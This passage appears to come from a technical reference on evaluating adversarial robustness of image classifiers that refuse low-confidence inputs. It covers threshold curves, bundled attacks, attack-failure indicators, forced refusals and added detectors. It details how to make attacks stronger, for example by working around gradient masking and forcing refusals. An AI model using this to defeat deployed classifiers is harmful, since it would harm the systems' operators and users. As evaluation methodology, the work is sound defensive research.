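On CIFAR-10, CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training against the type of attack both networks had trained on (a budget of 0.03 per pixel value), with an error of 68.4% versus 62.7%. It did much better against an unseen type, an L2 attack that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 2, with an error of 52.2% versus 98.4%. The 68.4% comes from the paper's main table, but its text gives 67.9%. The lower number matches the supplementary result for the looser requirement of keeping 98% of images, so it may have come from there.

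Stutz and colleagues also tested the stricter thresholds that keep 98% and 95% of correctly classified clean images. They concluded that robustness improved only slightly and that the extra refusals weren't worth it. In the next table, one attack on SVHN doesn't fit this conclusion. It can change only ten values in the image, but by any amount.

| Data and attack | Training method | Error, keeping 99% | Keeping 98% | Keeping 95% |
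|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seen | Adversarial training | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10, seen | CCAT | 68.4 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen L2 | Adversarial training | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen L2 | CCAT | 52.2 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| SVHN, ten values | Adversarial training | 73.6 | 57.9 | 38.9 |
| SVHN, ten values | CCAT | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

On CIFAR-10, results at one threshold provide nearly all the information that results at the other two do. On SVHN, rejecting another 4% of the correctly classified clean images nearly halves the error of adversarial training. CCAT is still far better, so the ranking doesn't change, but the drop would matter to an operator who already had the adversarially trained network.

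### What "false positive" means

"False positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. Stutz and colleagues treat correctly classified clean images as positives and successful attacks as negatives, so a false positive is an attack that the classifier accepts. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat attacked images as positives, so a false positive is a clean image that their detector flags. Work on safeguard classifiers, which block harmful requests to an AI system, uses the second convention, so a false positive is a harmless request that gets blocked.

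| Event | Stutz and colleagues | Hendrycks and Gimpel, and safeguard work |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input accepted | true positive | true negative |
| Clean input refused | false negative | false positive |
| Attack accepted | false positive | false negative |
| Attack refused | true negative | true positive |

A "1% false positive rate" can therefore mean that a classifier accepts only 1% of attacks or that it refuses only 1% of clean inputs. Anyone comparing two papers should first convert the reported rates into rates of accepted attacks and refused clean inputs.

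The false positive rate, as Stutz and colleagues define it, isn't quite a failure rate, because it leaves out inputs that the network already gets wrong without an attack. On CIFAR-10, against the attack seen in training, the false positive rate was 59.9% for CCAT and 47.6% for adversarial training. This gap of 12.3 points is larger than the 5.7-point gap in robust error because adversarial training makes more errors on clean images and so benefits more from leaving them out.

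### When the attack fails

In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) object that an ordinary ROC curve for detecting attacks gives a classifier no credit when an attack fails to change its answer. They argue that in real use an attack succeeds only if it both changes the answer and evades detection.

Suppose the classifier still labels the attacked versions of items 1 to 3 correctly, with confidences of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55. A detector that accepts every input scoring at least 0.5 would accept all ten attacked digits, so an ordinary detection curve would show a 100% miss rate. But the classifier labels three of the ten correctly, so the failure rate is 70%.

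Malinin and Gales replace the miss rate with the attacker's joint success rate, the share of all inputs for which the attack both changes the answer and evades detection. This measure has nearly the same form as the failure rate. They differ mainly on inputs like item 9, which the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The failure rate counts such an input if the wrong answer passes, while the joint success rate counts it only if the attack also changes the answer.

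Their other axis also differs from the success rate, because it is the share of clean inputs that pass, including those the classifier gets wrong. At t = 0.7, eight of the ten clean digits pass, but the classifier gets one of them, item 9, wrong. The share that pass is therefore 80%, while the success rate is 70%.

### Area under the curve

The area under an ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen clean input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one, with ties counted as half. Swapping the positives and negatives and reversing the score leaves the area unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel use the area because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, and different users will make different tradeoffs between the two kinds of error. That reason is sensible when nobody has a use in mind yet.

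For the ten digits, eight clean inputs have correct answers and five attacks turn a correct answer into a wrong one (items 4 to 8). Pairing each of these clean inputs with each of these attacks gives 40 pairs. The clean input has the higher confidence in 29 of them, so the area is 0.725. Summarising the curve as an area does not correct for a bad attack. With the scores from the early-stopping attack, the clean input has the higher confidence in all 40 pairs, so the area is 1, the maximum.

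Classifiers with the same area can also differ in the part of the curve that an operator would use. Suppose another classifier has the same clean scores and the same results for items 1 to 3, 9 and 10, but its highest wrong confidences for items 4 to 8 are 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.86 and 0.995. The clean inputs again win 29 of the 40 pairs, so its area is also 0.725.

| Threshold | Success rate, both classifiers | Failure rate, original | Failure rate, other classifier |
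|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 10% | 20% |

An operator who wants to keep all the correct clean answers should choose the other classifier, while one who can accept a success rate of 30% should choose the original. The area is no guide to either choice because it weights all pairs equally, including those that matter only at thresholds the operator would never use.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* finds another way the area mixes different cases. It computes the area from pairs of correct and incorrect answers under attack, and splits the pairs by whether the two answers have the same text. The total area is exactly the weighted average of the two groups' areas. A score could therefore rank answers well in one group and badly in the other, and we would see only a mediocre total.

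The area is badly misleading in one of Stutz and colleagues' results. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks by changing up to ten values in each image, using only attacks that don't require access to the network's internals. A normally trained network had an area of 0.94, and a network trained with TRADES had 0.84. At the threshold that kept 99% of correctly classified clean images, accepted attacks made up 66.1% for the normal network and 8.4% for TRADES.

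This happened partly because TRADES stopped most of the attacks from changing the answer. With no threshold, its error was 24.3% under attack and 15.2% on clean images, so the attacks produced new errors on only about 9% of the images. The area includes only successful attacks, so it leaves out the ones TRADES stopped, as Malinin and Gales objected. The normal network's high area also depends on thresholds that refuse more than 1% of the good clean images, and Stutz and colleagues had ruled out those thresholds.

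Malinin and Gales give credit for failed attacks, but they too reduce the curve to one number. They report the joint success rate at the threshold where it equals the share of clean inputs refused (the equal error rate). If we use the failure rate in place of the joint success rate, this threshold is t = 0.75 for the ten digits, and both shares are 40%. Few operators would accept a classifier that refuses 40% of clean inputs, so knowing its performance at that threshold wouldn't help them much.

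## Checking that the attack was strong enough at every threshold

When an attack finds a confident wrong answer, the classifier can certainly fail on that input. When it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The stored highest wrong confidence can therefore be too low but not too high, and so can the failure rate computed from it. Write $\hat M_n$ for the value an attack stored for input n, $M_n$ for the true maximum and $\hat F$ for the measured failure rate. For thresholds above 1/2, the measured rate falls short of the true one by

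$$F(t)-\hat F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat M_n< t\le M_n\big]$$

The success rate doesn't depend on the attack, so a weak attack can only move points on the curve to the left, which makes the classifier look better than it is.

The shortfall varies with the threshold t because an input adds to it only when t is above the input's stored score and at or below its true maximum. On the ten digits, the early-stopping attack had no shortfall at t = 0.5 but a shortfall of 40 points at t = 0.75.

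This can make two curves cross when the true curves don't. Suppose a second classifier has the same clean scores as the first but a failure rate ten percentage points higher at every threshold in the table. The attack finds the true maximum confidences for the first classifier but tends to stall at about 0.8 on the second.

| Threshold | Success rate, both | First classifier, measured and true failure | Second, measured failure | Second, true failure |
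|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

Someone reading the measured rates would choose the second classifier for strict thresholds, and would be wrong.

### Combining attacks input by input

Papers often list the error rate under each of several attacks and take the highest as the worst case. This can understate the true worst case, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each input. Goodfellow gives an example with two test inputs. Attack 1 fools the model only on the first and attack 2 only on the second, so the highest error rate is 50%, but an attacker who uses the right attack on each input reaches 100%. With n inputs and n attacks that each fool the model on a different input, the highest error rate is 1/n, while the true figure is still 100%.

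Goodfellow's remedy, bundling, is to run every attack on every input and keep the strongest result for each input. For a threshold curve, the strongest result is the highest confidence in a wrong class, and the evaluator has to take this maximum before counting failures. Drawing one curve per attack and following the worst of them can undercount failures. For example, two of the ten digits (items 8 and 9) have a true maximum above 0.9. If one attack finds the maximum only for item 8 and another only for item 9, each curve shows 10% failure at t = 0.9, while the bundle shows 20%.

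Random restarts are a simple form of bundling, because each starting point acts as a separate attack. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total on SVHN and compared the best individual runs with the worst case for each image. The figures are robust error in percent, at the threshold that keeps 99% of correctly classified clean images.

| Training method | Best single run | Next four runs | Worst case per image |
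|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 23.6 | 12.5 to 13.7 | 39.1 |
| Adversarial training | 52.1 | 51.4 to 52.0 | 56.0 |

One good run against adversarial training breaks nearly every image that the bundle breaks. But different runs against CCAT break different images, so the bundle adds 15.5 points and CCAT's lead shrinks from 28.5 points to 16.9. Such a large gain is also a reason to doubt that the bundle has found every image that can be broken.

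Later results support that doubt. With the stronger attacks mentioned earlier, *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports an error on SVHN of 54.7% for CCAT and 53.9% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold, so CCAT no longer leads. The comparison with the earlier results isn't exact, because the paper allows a slightly larger budget, sets the threshold to refuse 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%, and counts refusing a clean image as an error. The stricter threshold might help adversarial training more than CCAT. Still, the paper attributes CCAT's poor results to the stronger attacks, and the SVHN reversal in the first section of this reference looks much less certain.

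### Rerunning the attack at chosen thresholds

Knowing t helps an attacker with limited computing time, and an evaluator can use the same advantage to test a swept curve. They pick three thresholds above 1/2, such as the likely operating point and one on either side, and do the following at each:

1. Set aside the inputs whose stored score already reaches t, because they already count as failures.
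2. Spend the computing time of the first run on the remaining inputs, starting from the best stored version of each and from new random points. Stop work on an input once its wrong confidence reaches t.
3. Add the new failures to the swept failure rate and report the gap between the two figures.

Suppose the first run on the ten digits had stored 0.72 for item 7 and 0.88 for item 8, instead of the true values, 0.86 and 0.93.

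| Threshold | Inputs to attack again | Failure rate from sweep | Failure rate after rerun | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 0.75 | 7 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The new scores should be added to the stored record before the thresholds are swept again. A wrong prediction with confidence 0.93 found during the rerun at t = 0.9 also counts at every lower threshold, so three reruns can correct many more than three points on the curve. They add at most three attack runs.

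A gap may come mostly from the extra computing time rather than from knowing t, but either way the first curve was too optimistic. The gap's importance depends on its size relative to the claim. For example, if reruns raise one classifier's failure rate by five points, its three-point lead over another classifier can't be trusted until both have been rerun the same way. A gap of zero is weaker evidence that the first curve was accurate, because a rerun with the same method can get stuck in the same places.

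### More steps, and attacks without gradients

Running the attack for longer can give false reassurance that it was strong enough. In the SVHN tests of PGD-Conf described earlier, doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 barely raised CCAT's error, which suggested convergence, but the full bundle found far more failures. The evaluator should therefore vary the starting points and the type of attack as well as the number of steps.

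A gradient attack can also fail because the gradient is useless, which is called gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two-class models, trained on voting data, that often give one class a confidence of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Limited numerical precision then makes the gradient zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. A maximum-confidence attack would store a confidence of 0 in the wrong class for such an input, and the classifier would look perfect at every threshold.

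The usual way around this is for the attack to compute gradients from the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into confidences that add up to 1. The stored record should still contain the confidences, since they determine what passes the threshold.

Attacks that use only the model's scores help expose gradient masking. One such attack, Square, tries random changes and keeps those that help. Gradients give an attacker extra information, so if Square reaches higher wrong confidences than the gradient attack on many inputs, something is probably wrong with the gradient attack. If Square reaches lower ones, that is only weak evidence that the gradient attack worked, because searching without gradients is harder and may fail too.

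Evaluators often miss a defence's failures even when they design an attack for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with attacks adapted to them. A recurring fault in those attacks was an objective whose best value didn't correspond to the strongest attack, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. An attack that seeks the highest wrong confidence doesn't have this fault at thresholds above 1/2, so the main thing left to check is the optimisation.

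### Six signs of a failing attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned common faults into automatic checks, each with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Approximate the gradient of the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
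| Silent success | The attack finds an error on the way but returns a later input that isn't one | Keep the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

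They recommend checking the first two on about ten inputs before running the full attack, and the next three on the attack's results. If the attack fails but triggers none of these, they recommend finishing with the unconstrained test. In 2021 they found the silent-success fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including CleverHans.

Two of the indicators need a small change for a threshold curve. Silent success should cover any input for which the attack returns an image with lower wrong-class confidence than the highest it found during the run, even if the classifier gets both images wrong. The unconstrained test should apply at each threshold. With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn a 3 into another test image, such as a 7 that the classifier accepts at 0.99, so the measured failure rate for the 3s should be 100% at every threshold up to 0.99. An attack that reaches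 100% at t = 0.5 but only 60% at t = 0.95 has trouble raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong class.

Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on defences with known evaluation errors, using 100 test images for each. For four of these defences, the table shows the percentage of images on which each defence held under the original attack, two ready-made attacks and a repaired attack. The ready-made attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between logits.

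| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit differences | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (saturates the scores) | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All (makes gradients noisy) | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| One detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection (adds a class for attacks) | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

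Each ready-made attack nearly fails on a defence that the other breaks, which is a strong practical reason to bundle the attacks. The repaired attack also comes second twice, by one image each time. Pintor and colleagues caution that an evaluation with no warning signs may still miss a stronger attack.

Both versions of APGD belong to AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks by Croce and Hein. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over ten percentage points. But AutoAttack searches for misclassifications, so it can't replace a maximum-confidence attack. *Auto-ART* also cites evidence of gradient masking in networks trained with TRADES under some settings and describes the reliability of evaluation as still contested.

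The same attack can perform very differently from one library to another. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same limit on calls to the model. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined, over a range of perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, which they attribute to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Their score favors small changes to the image, so their ranking may not hold if attacks are scored on confidence instead. An evaluator can still use the same method by comparing each attack's threshold curve with the best curve from all the attacks combined. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes robustness results as particularly sensitive to how an attack is set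 up and implemented.

### Planting an error for the attack to find

When an attack fails in any of these checks, we can't tell whether an adversarial example existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by changing the classifier so that every test image has a known adversarial example.

For each image, the test samples points well inside the perturbation budget and points at its edge. It replaces only the network's last layer with a two-class layer trained to separate the inner points from the edge points. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is within the budget and changes the answer. The test then runs the original attack on the altered network. An attack passes if it finds an error for at least 95% of the images.

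They also try random sampling with about as many model calls. If random sampling does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

The test would have flagged eleven of thirteen published defences with weak evaluations. In one case, the attack found the planted error for only 4% of images because a bug let the network's normalisation layers change during the attack. Fixing the bug and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score on the test, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

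For systems with a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues plant only errors that the detector accepts. An attack might pass this test while ignoring the detector, so a reliable attack must also pass a second test, which reverses the detector's decisions and requires the attack to find an error that the detector would normally reject.

The test's two misses show that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a good attack. One evaluation used a sound attack but gave it the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so on some images the attack corrected a mistake. The altered classifiers get every clean image right, so their predicted labels match the true ones and the test can't reveal this bug. In the other evaluation, random sampling alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

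The published test checks only whether the attack finds an error. For a threshold curve, an evaluator could also record the altered network's confidence in each planted error. Those confidences give a failure rate that the attack should match or exceed at every threshold, so the evaluator could see if the attack falls short only at strict thresholds. But the altered network has just two classes, so this check wouldn't reveal an attack that picks the wrong target class out of ten.

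### Whether the curve is believable at half the budget

A last check uses a known theorem and requires no new attack. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a classifier that can refuse inputs and is robust at budget ε can be turned into one that never refuses and is equally robust at ε/2, though the resulting classifier takes an impractical amount of computation.

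To apply this to a curve, let A(t) be the share of inputs that the classifier answers correctly when clean and for which no allowed change produces an accepted wrong answer. The theorem guarantees that the new classifier answers at least a share A(t) of inputs correctly under any attack of size up to ε/2. For thresholds above 1/2, A(t) is the share of inputs with a correct clean answer, clean confidence of at least t and highest wrong confidence below t. A(t) is at least S(t) − F(t), so the curve alone is enough to calculate a lower bound.

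Suppose an attacker moves an input x that counts toward A(t) by at most ε/2, to x'. If the original classifier labels x', the label is correct, because x' is within ε of x. If it rejects x', the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x' for an input that the original one labels. At least one exists, because x itself is in range. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct too.

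On the ten digits at t = 0.62, the full attack gives A = 40% and the early-stopping attack gives 80%. If the best known classifiers without refusal reached 60% at half the budget, the 80% figure would be suspect.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. The claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9, when the best classifier reached only 30% at a budget of 1.45. Most of the 14 evaluations used fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

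The theorem doesn't prove such claims false, and a detector might contain a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr doubts the claims because he also judges that unlimited computing time at test would not make today's classifiers much more robust. Some evidence supports this judgement, but no proof does. The theorem doesn't yield a usable classifier either, because searching the neighbourhood of a refused input is intractable for a neural network. The theorem also requires a measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches (the number of adjacent altered pixels) doesn't.

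A curve from a weak attack can easily pass this check. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier Tramèr cites had an accuracy of about 79% at a budget of 4/255, roughly half the 0.03 that Stutz and colleagues used. CCAT's robust error of 68.4% implies an accuracy far below 79%, and an attack that found only half as many errors would also have passed.

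## Counting forced refusals and adding a separate detector

The failure rate does not count refusals under attack as failures. An attacker who lowers the classifier's confidence until it refuses every input therefore produces a failure rate of zero.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) also counts refusals as errors on clean inputs but not on attacked ones. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues do the same in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) when they plot accuracy against the size of the attacker's change. Suppose a classifier gets 88% of clean images right, refuses 10% and gets 2% wrong. Under this rule, its accuracy is 88% with no attack and 98% as soon as the attacker makes any change, even one that doesn't affect the scores.

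The convention is reasonable if a refusal causes little trouble, but that often isn't the case. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to classify an altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to take over.

An attacker can also overwhelm the people who review refused inputs without causing any wrong answers. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that failed attacks pushed 66% to 91% of attacked confident decisions below a threshold of 0.85.

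### A second run for refusals

To measure forced refusals, the evaluator runs a second attack that minimises the classifier's top confidence. Write $Q_n$ for the lowest top confidence that any allowed change reaches on input n. The share of inputs on which the attacker can get either a wrong answer or a refusal is then

$$U(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[M_n\ge t\ \text{ or }\ Q_n<t\big],\qquad t>\tfrac12$$

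One run of the second attack is enough for every threshold, by the same argument as for the first. This includes thresholds below one half, because a refusal depends only on the top score, not on which class has it.

A gradient method has trouble lowering the maximum of ten scores because each step pushes down the top class and may push another up in its place. Chen and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, $\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\sum_k e^{\tau z_k}$, where $z_k$ are the logits and τ is 100. The approximation stays close to the maximum but responds to every class near the top. They run 200 steps from the unaltered image and from random starting points, and repeat the attack with three step sizes.

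A weak attack again makes the classifier look better than it is, because the stored value of $Q_n$ can be too high but not too low. The first attack often passes through low-confidence inputs on its way to a wrong class, so it should record the lowest top confidence it sees. This requires no extra attack steps, and the second attack can then try to find a lower value.

For the ten digits, let the lowest top confidences be 0.87, 0.69, 0.58, 0.44, 0.42, 0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.48 and 0.45, in order.

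| Threshold | Wrong answer passes | Wrong answer passes or classifier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 100% |

The threshold t = 0.9 is the best of the three if only wrong answers count, but the worst if refusals count too, because at that threshold the attacker can prevent a correct answer on every digit.

### Why a stricter threshold cannot help

If an allowed change flips a correctly classified clean input to a wrong class, that change can be applied gradually, moving in a straight line from the clean input to the altered one. Every point on the line is within the budget, because it results from a smaller version of the same change.

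The true class has the highest score at the start of the line but not at the end. If the scores change continuously, the true class must tie with another class for the highest score somewhere along the line. The two tied scores can't add up to more than 1, so each is at most 1/2. The classifier therefore refuses that input at any threshold above 1/2.

Item 7's highest wrong confidence is 0.86, so raising t to 0.9 stops the wrong answer, but the attacker can still force a refusal by lowering the top confidence to 0.38. The attacker can't flip items 1 to 3 at all, but can force refusals on them once the threshold rises past 0.58, 0.69 and 0.87 respectively. An input that the classifier gets wrong without an attack counts at every threshold, because the classifier either answers the clean version wrongly or refuses it.

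So U(t) never decreases as t increases, and it is never below the error under attack with no threshold. If a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer, the best policy under attack is never to refuse.

The tie also gives the evaluator a cheap check. If a digit has a correct clean answer and a stored wrong confidence above 1/2, but its stored lowest top confidence is also well above 1/2, the second attack has failed. Scoring some points on the line between the clean image and the stored attacked one will usually repair the record. (An ordinary image file has only 256 brightness levels, so the exact tie may fall between two images that a file can hold.)

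### Counting only refusals of small changes

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise between ignoring forced refusals and counting them all. They count a refusal as an error if the attacker needed only a small change to cause it, and accept refusals of larger changes. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the boundary as a fraction of the budget:

$$U_\alpha=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[x_n+\delta\text{ refused}],\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[x_n+\delta\text{ accepted and wrong}]\Big)$$

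At α = 1 every forced refusal counts, which gives U(t) for a classifier with a confidence threshold. At α = 0 only refusals of clean inputs count. For the ten digits, the error at α = 0 is 70% at t = 0.5, 50% at t = 0.75 and 60% at t = 0.9. It rises at t = 0.9 because the classifier now refuses six clean digits.

The formula requires two attacks. An inner attack searches the smaller budget, αε, for an input that the classifier refuses, and an outer attack searches the full budget for an accepted wrong answer. For a confidence threshold, the inner attack minimises top confidence, and the outer attack is a maximum-confidence attack. Each α above 0 needs its own inner run, but the same run works for every threshold t.

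The next table gives some of their error rates, in percent, for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold, for CCAT, and for their own defence, CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection). CPR searches a small neighbourhood of each input for a point where the network's answer changes, and refuses the input if it finds one. Each defence refuses about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets.

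| Defence | MNIST, α = 0 | MNIST, α = 0.05 | SVHN, α = 0 | SVHN, α = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, threshold | 8.4 | 8.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| CCAT | 16.8 | 92.6 | 54.7 | 100 | 72.3 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 3.9 | 3.9 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

CCAT performs very poorly once refusals forced by small changes count as errors. In a separate MNIST test with a budget of 0.4, it refused only 1.82% of clean images, but for 99.3% of the test images some change of at most 0.02 per pixel forced a refusal, which is roughly how CCAT is trained to behave.

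On SVHN and CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 is less than half a brightness level, so saving the image as an ordinary file would round the change away. But CCAT's error is still 100% at α = 0.15, which is slightly more than one level, so rounding probably doesn't explain the result.

Chen and colleagues present this as a general weakness of earlier work, which did not penalise refusing altered inputs, but their results support a narrower claim. Of the five earlier defences they tested, only CCAT got much worse at small α, while the other four hardly changed.

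CPR has the same weakness at larger α. The next table gives the percentage of images on which each network withstood attack. The last column uses the strongest single inner attack, so the true percentages may be lower.

| Data and training | No refusals | CPR, α = 0 | CPR, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84.7 | 96.1 | at most 12.3 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3 | 95.8 | at most 0.4 |
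| SVHN, adversarial training | 45.1 | 55.8 | at most 42.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.6 | 56.7 | at most 44.4 |

When every refusal counts, CPR does worse than the same network without it in all four rows, as the argument about thresholds would predict. The MNIST figures are so low because CPR refuses an image if a further change of 0.1 would alter the answer. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can therefore deny a correct answer wherever a change of 0.4 would flip the underlying network, and at 0.4 both MNIST networks have an accuracy of zero. The same margin helps against wrong answers. To get one accepted, the attacker has to go 0.1 past the boundary, so only images that the network gets wrong within 0.2 are at risk. (Both statements assume that CPR's search always finds a change of answer if there is one.)

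Someone who can put a price on refusals can reduce the results over all α to one number. If refusing a change of size r costs $(1-r/\epsilon)^p$ and a wrong answer costs 1, the average loss is

$$p\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{p-1}\,U_\alpha\,d\alpha$$

A larger p puts more of the weight on small changes, which can change how methods rank. On MNIST, adversarial training with a threshold has a lower loss than CPR at p = 1 (0.117 against 0.295) but a higher loss at p = 4 (0.087 against 0.059).

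The penalty for refusing an input may not need to depend on how much the attacker changed it. Chen and colleagues reason that a classifier ought to get slightly altered inputs right, while refusing may be the best it can do with heavily altered ones. That is a fair standard for judging a classifier, but a car that can't read a sign faces the same problem whether the attacker changed the pixels by 0.001 or 0.03. An attacker who wants refusals will also use the whole budget, so α = 1 is the right setting for that attacker.

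### A detector with its own cut-off

Some systems leave the classifier's answer unchanged and add a separate detector that scores how suspicious each input looks. The system refuses any input that scores above a cut-off, d. The attacker then needs an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector scores at d or below.

If the system has no confidence threshold, the cut-off doesn't affect which class the classifier picks. The evaluator can therefore store one number for each test input, the lowest detector score among the candidates that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker wins at exactly the cut-offs that are at least this high. Suppose an attack on one digit has found four candidates:

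| Candidate | Classifier's answer | Confidence | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | wrong | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C | wrong | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | correct | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The number to store is 0.30, from C. D has a lower detector score, but the classifier classifies it correctly, so an attack that only minimised the detector score would move towards a useless input.

If the system also requires a confidence of at least t, the evaluator can no longer keep just one number. A is the only candidate that succeeds at t = 0.9 and d = 0.85, B is the only one at t = 0.7 and d = 0.7, and C is the only one at t = 0.5 and d = 0.4, so the evaluator has to keep the confidence and detector score of all three. It can discard a candidate's pair of scores only if another wrong candidate has an equal or higher confidence and an equal or lower detector score.

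A common way to find these pairs is to maximise the confidence minus a multiple of the detector score, repeating this for several multiples. With the numbers above, that would never select B, because A or C always scores higher. It is safer to fix d and look for the most confident wrong answer that the detector accepts. Each run covers every t above one half, so ten detector cut-offs take ten runs.

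Forced refusals are simpler, even with two cut-offs. The system refuses if the top confidence is below t or the detector score is above d, and the attacker needs to cause only one of these. Two separate numbers therefore cover every combination of t and d: the lowest top confidence and the highest detector score that any allowed change can produce.

### When confidence gives an attack away

A second cut-off is most useful if the attacker can't satisfy both cut-offs at once. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) report such a conflict in *SafetyNet*, whose detector compares the pattern of active units in a late layer of the network with stored examples. They found that attacked images the network put in a wrong class with high confidence tended to have stranger patterns, which made them easier to detect. Images just past the boundary between two classes were harder to detect, but the network's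 confidence was low.

Lu and colleagues therefore added a confidence rule. On CIFAR-10, the system also refuses an image if the second-highest class has more than a quarter of the top class's confidence, which rejects 7.2% of clean images. The table compares SafetyNet with an earlier detector, a small network attached to the classifier. All the attacks tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. The undetected errors are the percentage of attacked images that fooled both, without and with the confidence rule.

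| Attack | SafetyNet: mean confidence | SafetyNet: undetected errors | Earlier detector: mean confidence | Earlier detector: undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (few values changed) | 74.0% | 19.7 → 9.9 | 95.7% | 20.7 → 19.7 |
| L2 (small Euclidean length) | 69.4% | 18.7 → 7.3 | 96.7% | 12.3 → 11.6 |
| Fast gradient sign | 74.7% | 6.9 → 3.4 | 79.2% | 1.9 → 1.2 |
| DeepFool | 73.7% | 22.0 → 8.3 | 73.7% | 96.2 → 35.4 |

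The first two rows suggest that the conflict comes from the detector and isn't a general property of attacked images. Against the earlier detector, the L0 and L2 attacks produced wrong answers at about 96% confidence, and the confidence rule hardly helped. DeepFool is poor evidence here because it stops as soon as the answer changes, which leads to low confidence against both detectors.

The SafetyNet figures are probably too favourable. Lu and colleagues designed the detector to give an attacker almost no gradient, so the low confidences may partly reflect the attacks' failure to optimise. The attacks also don't seem to have targeted the confidence rule. Against the earlier detector, DeepFool had an undetected error rate of 96.2%, and the rule refused 63.2% of its images. Applying the rule to the finished attacks would reduce that rate to 35.4%, which matches the reported figure. An attack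 that searched for the best pairs of confidence and detector score could do better.

### A published threshold plot

Sotgiu and colleagues build the detector into the class scores. Their system, Deep Neural Rejection, trains a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler kind of classifier, on the signals from each of several layers of a network. A final SVM combines the results into one score per class. These scores are meant to fall as an input moves away from the training data. The system refuses an input unless its highest score is above a threshold, θ, which is again the only setting to sweep.

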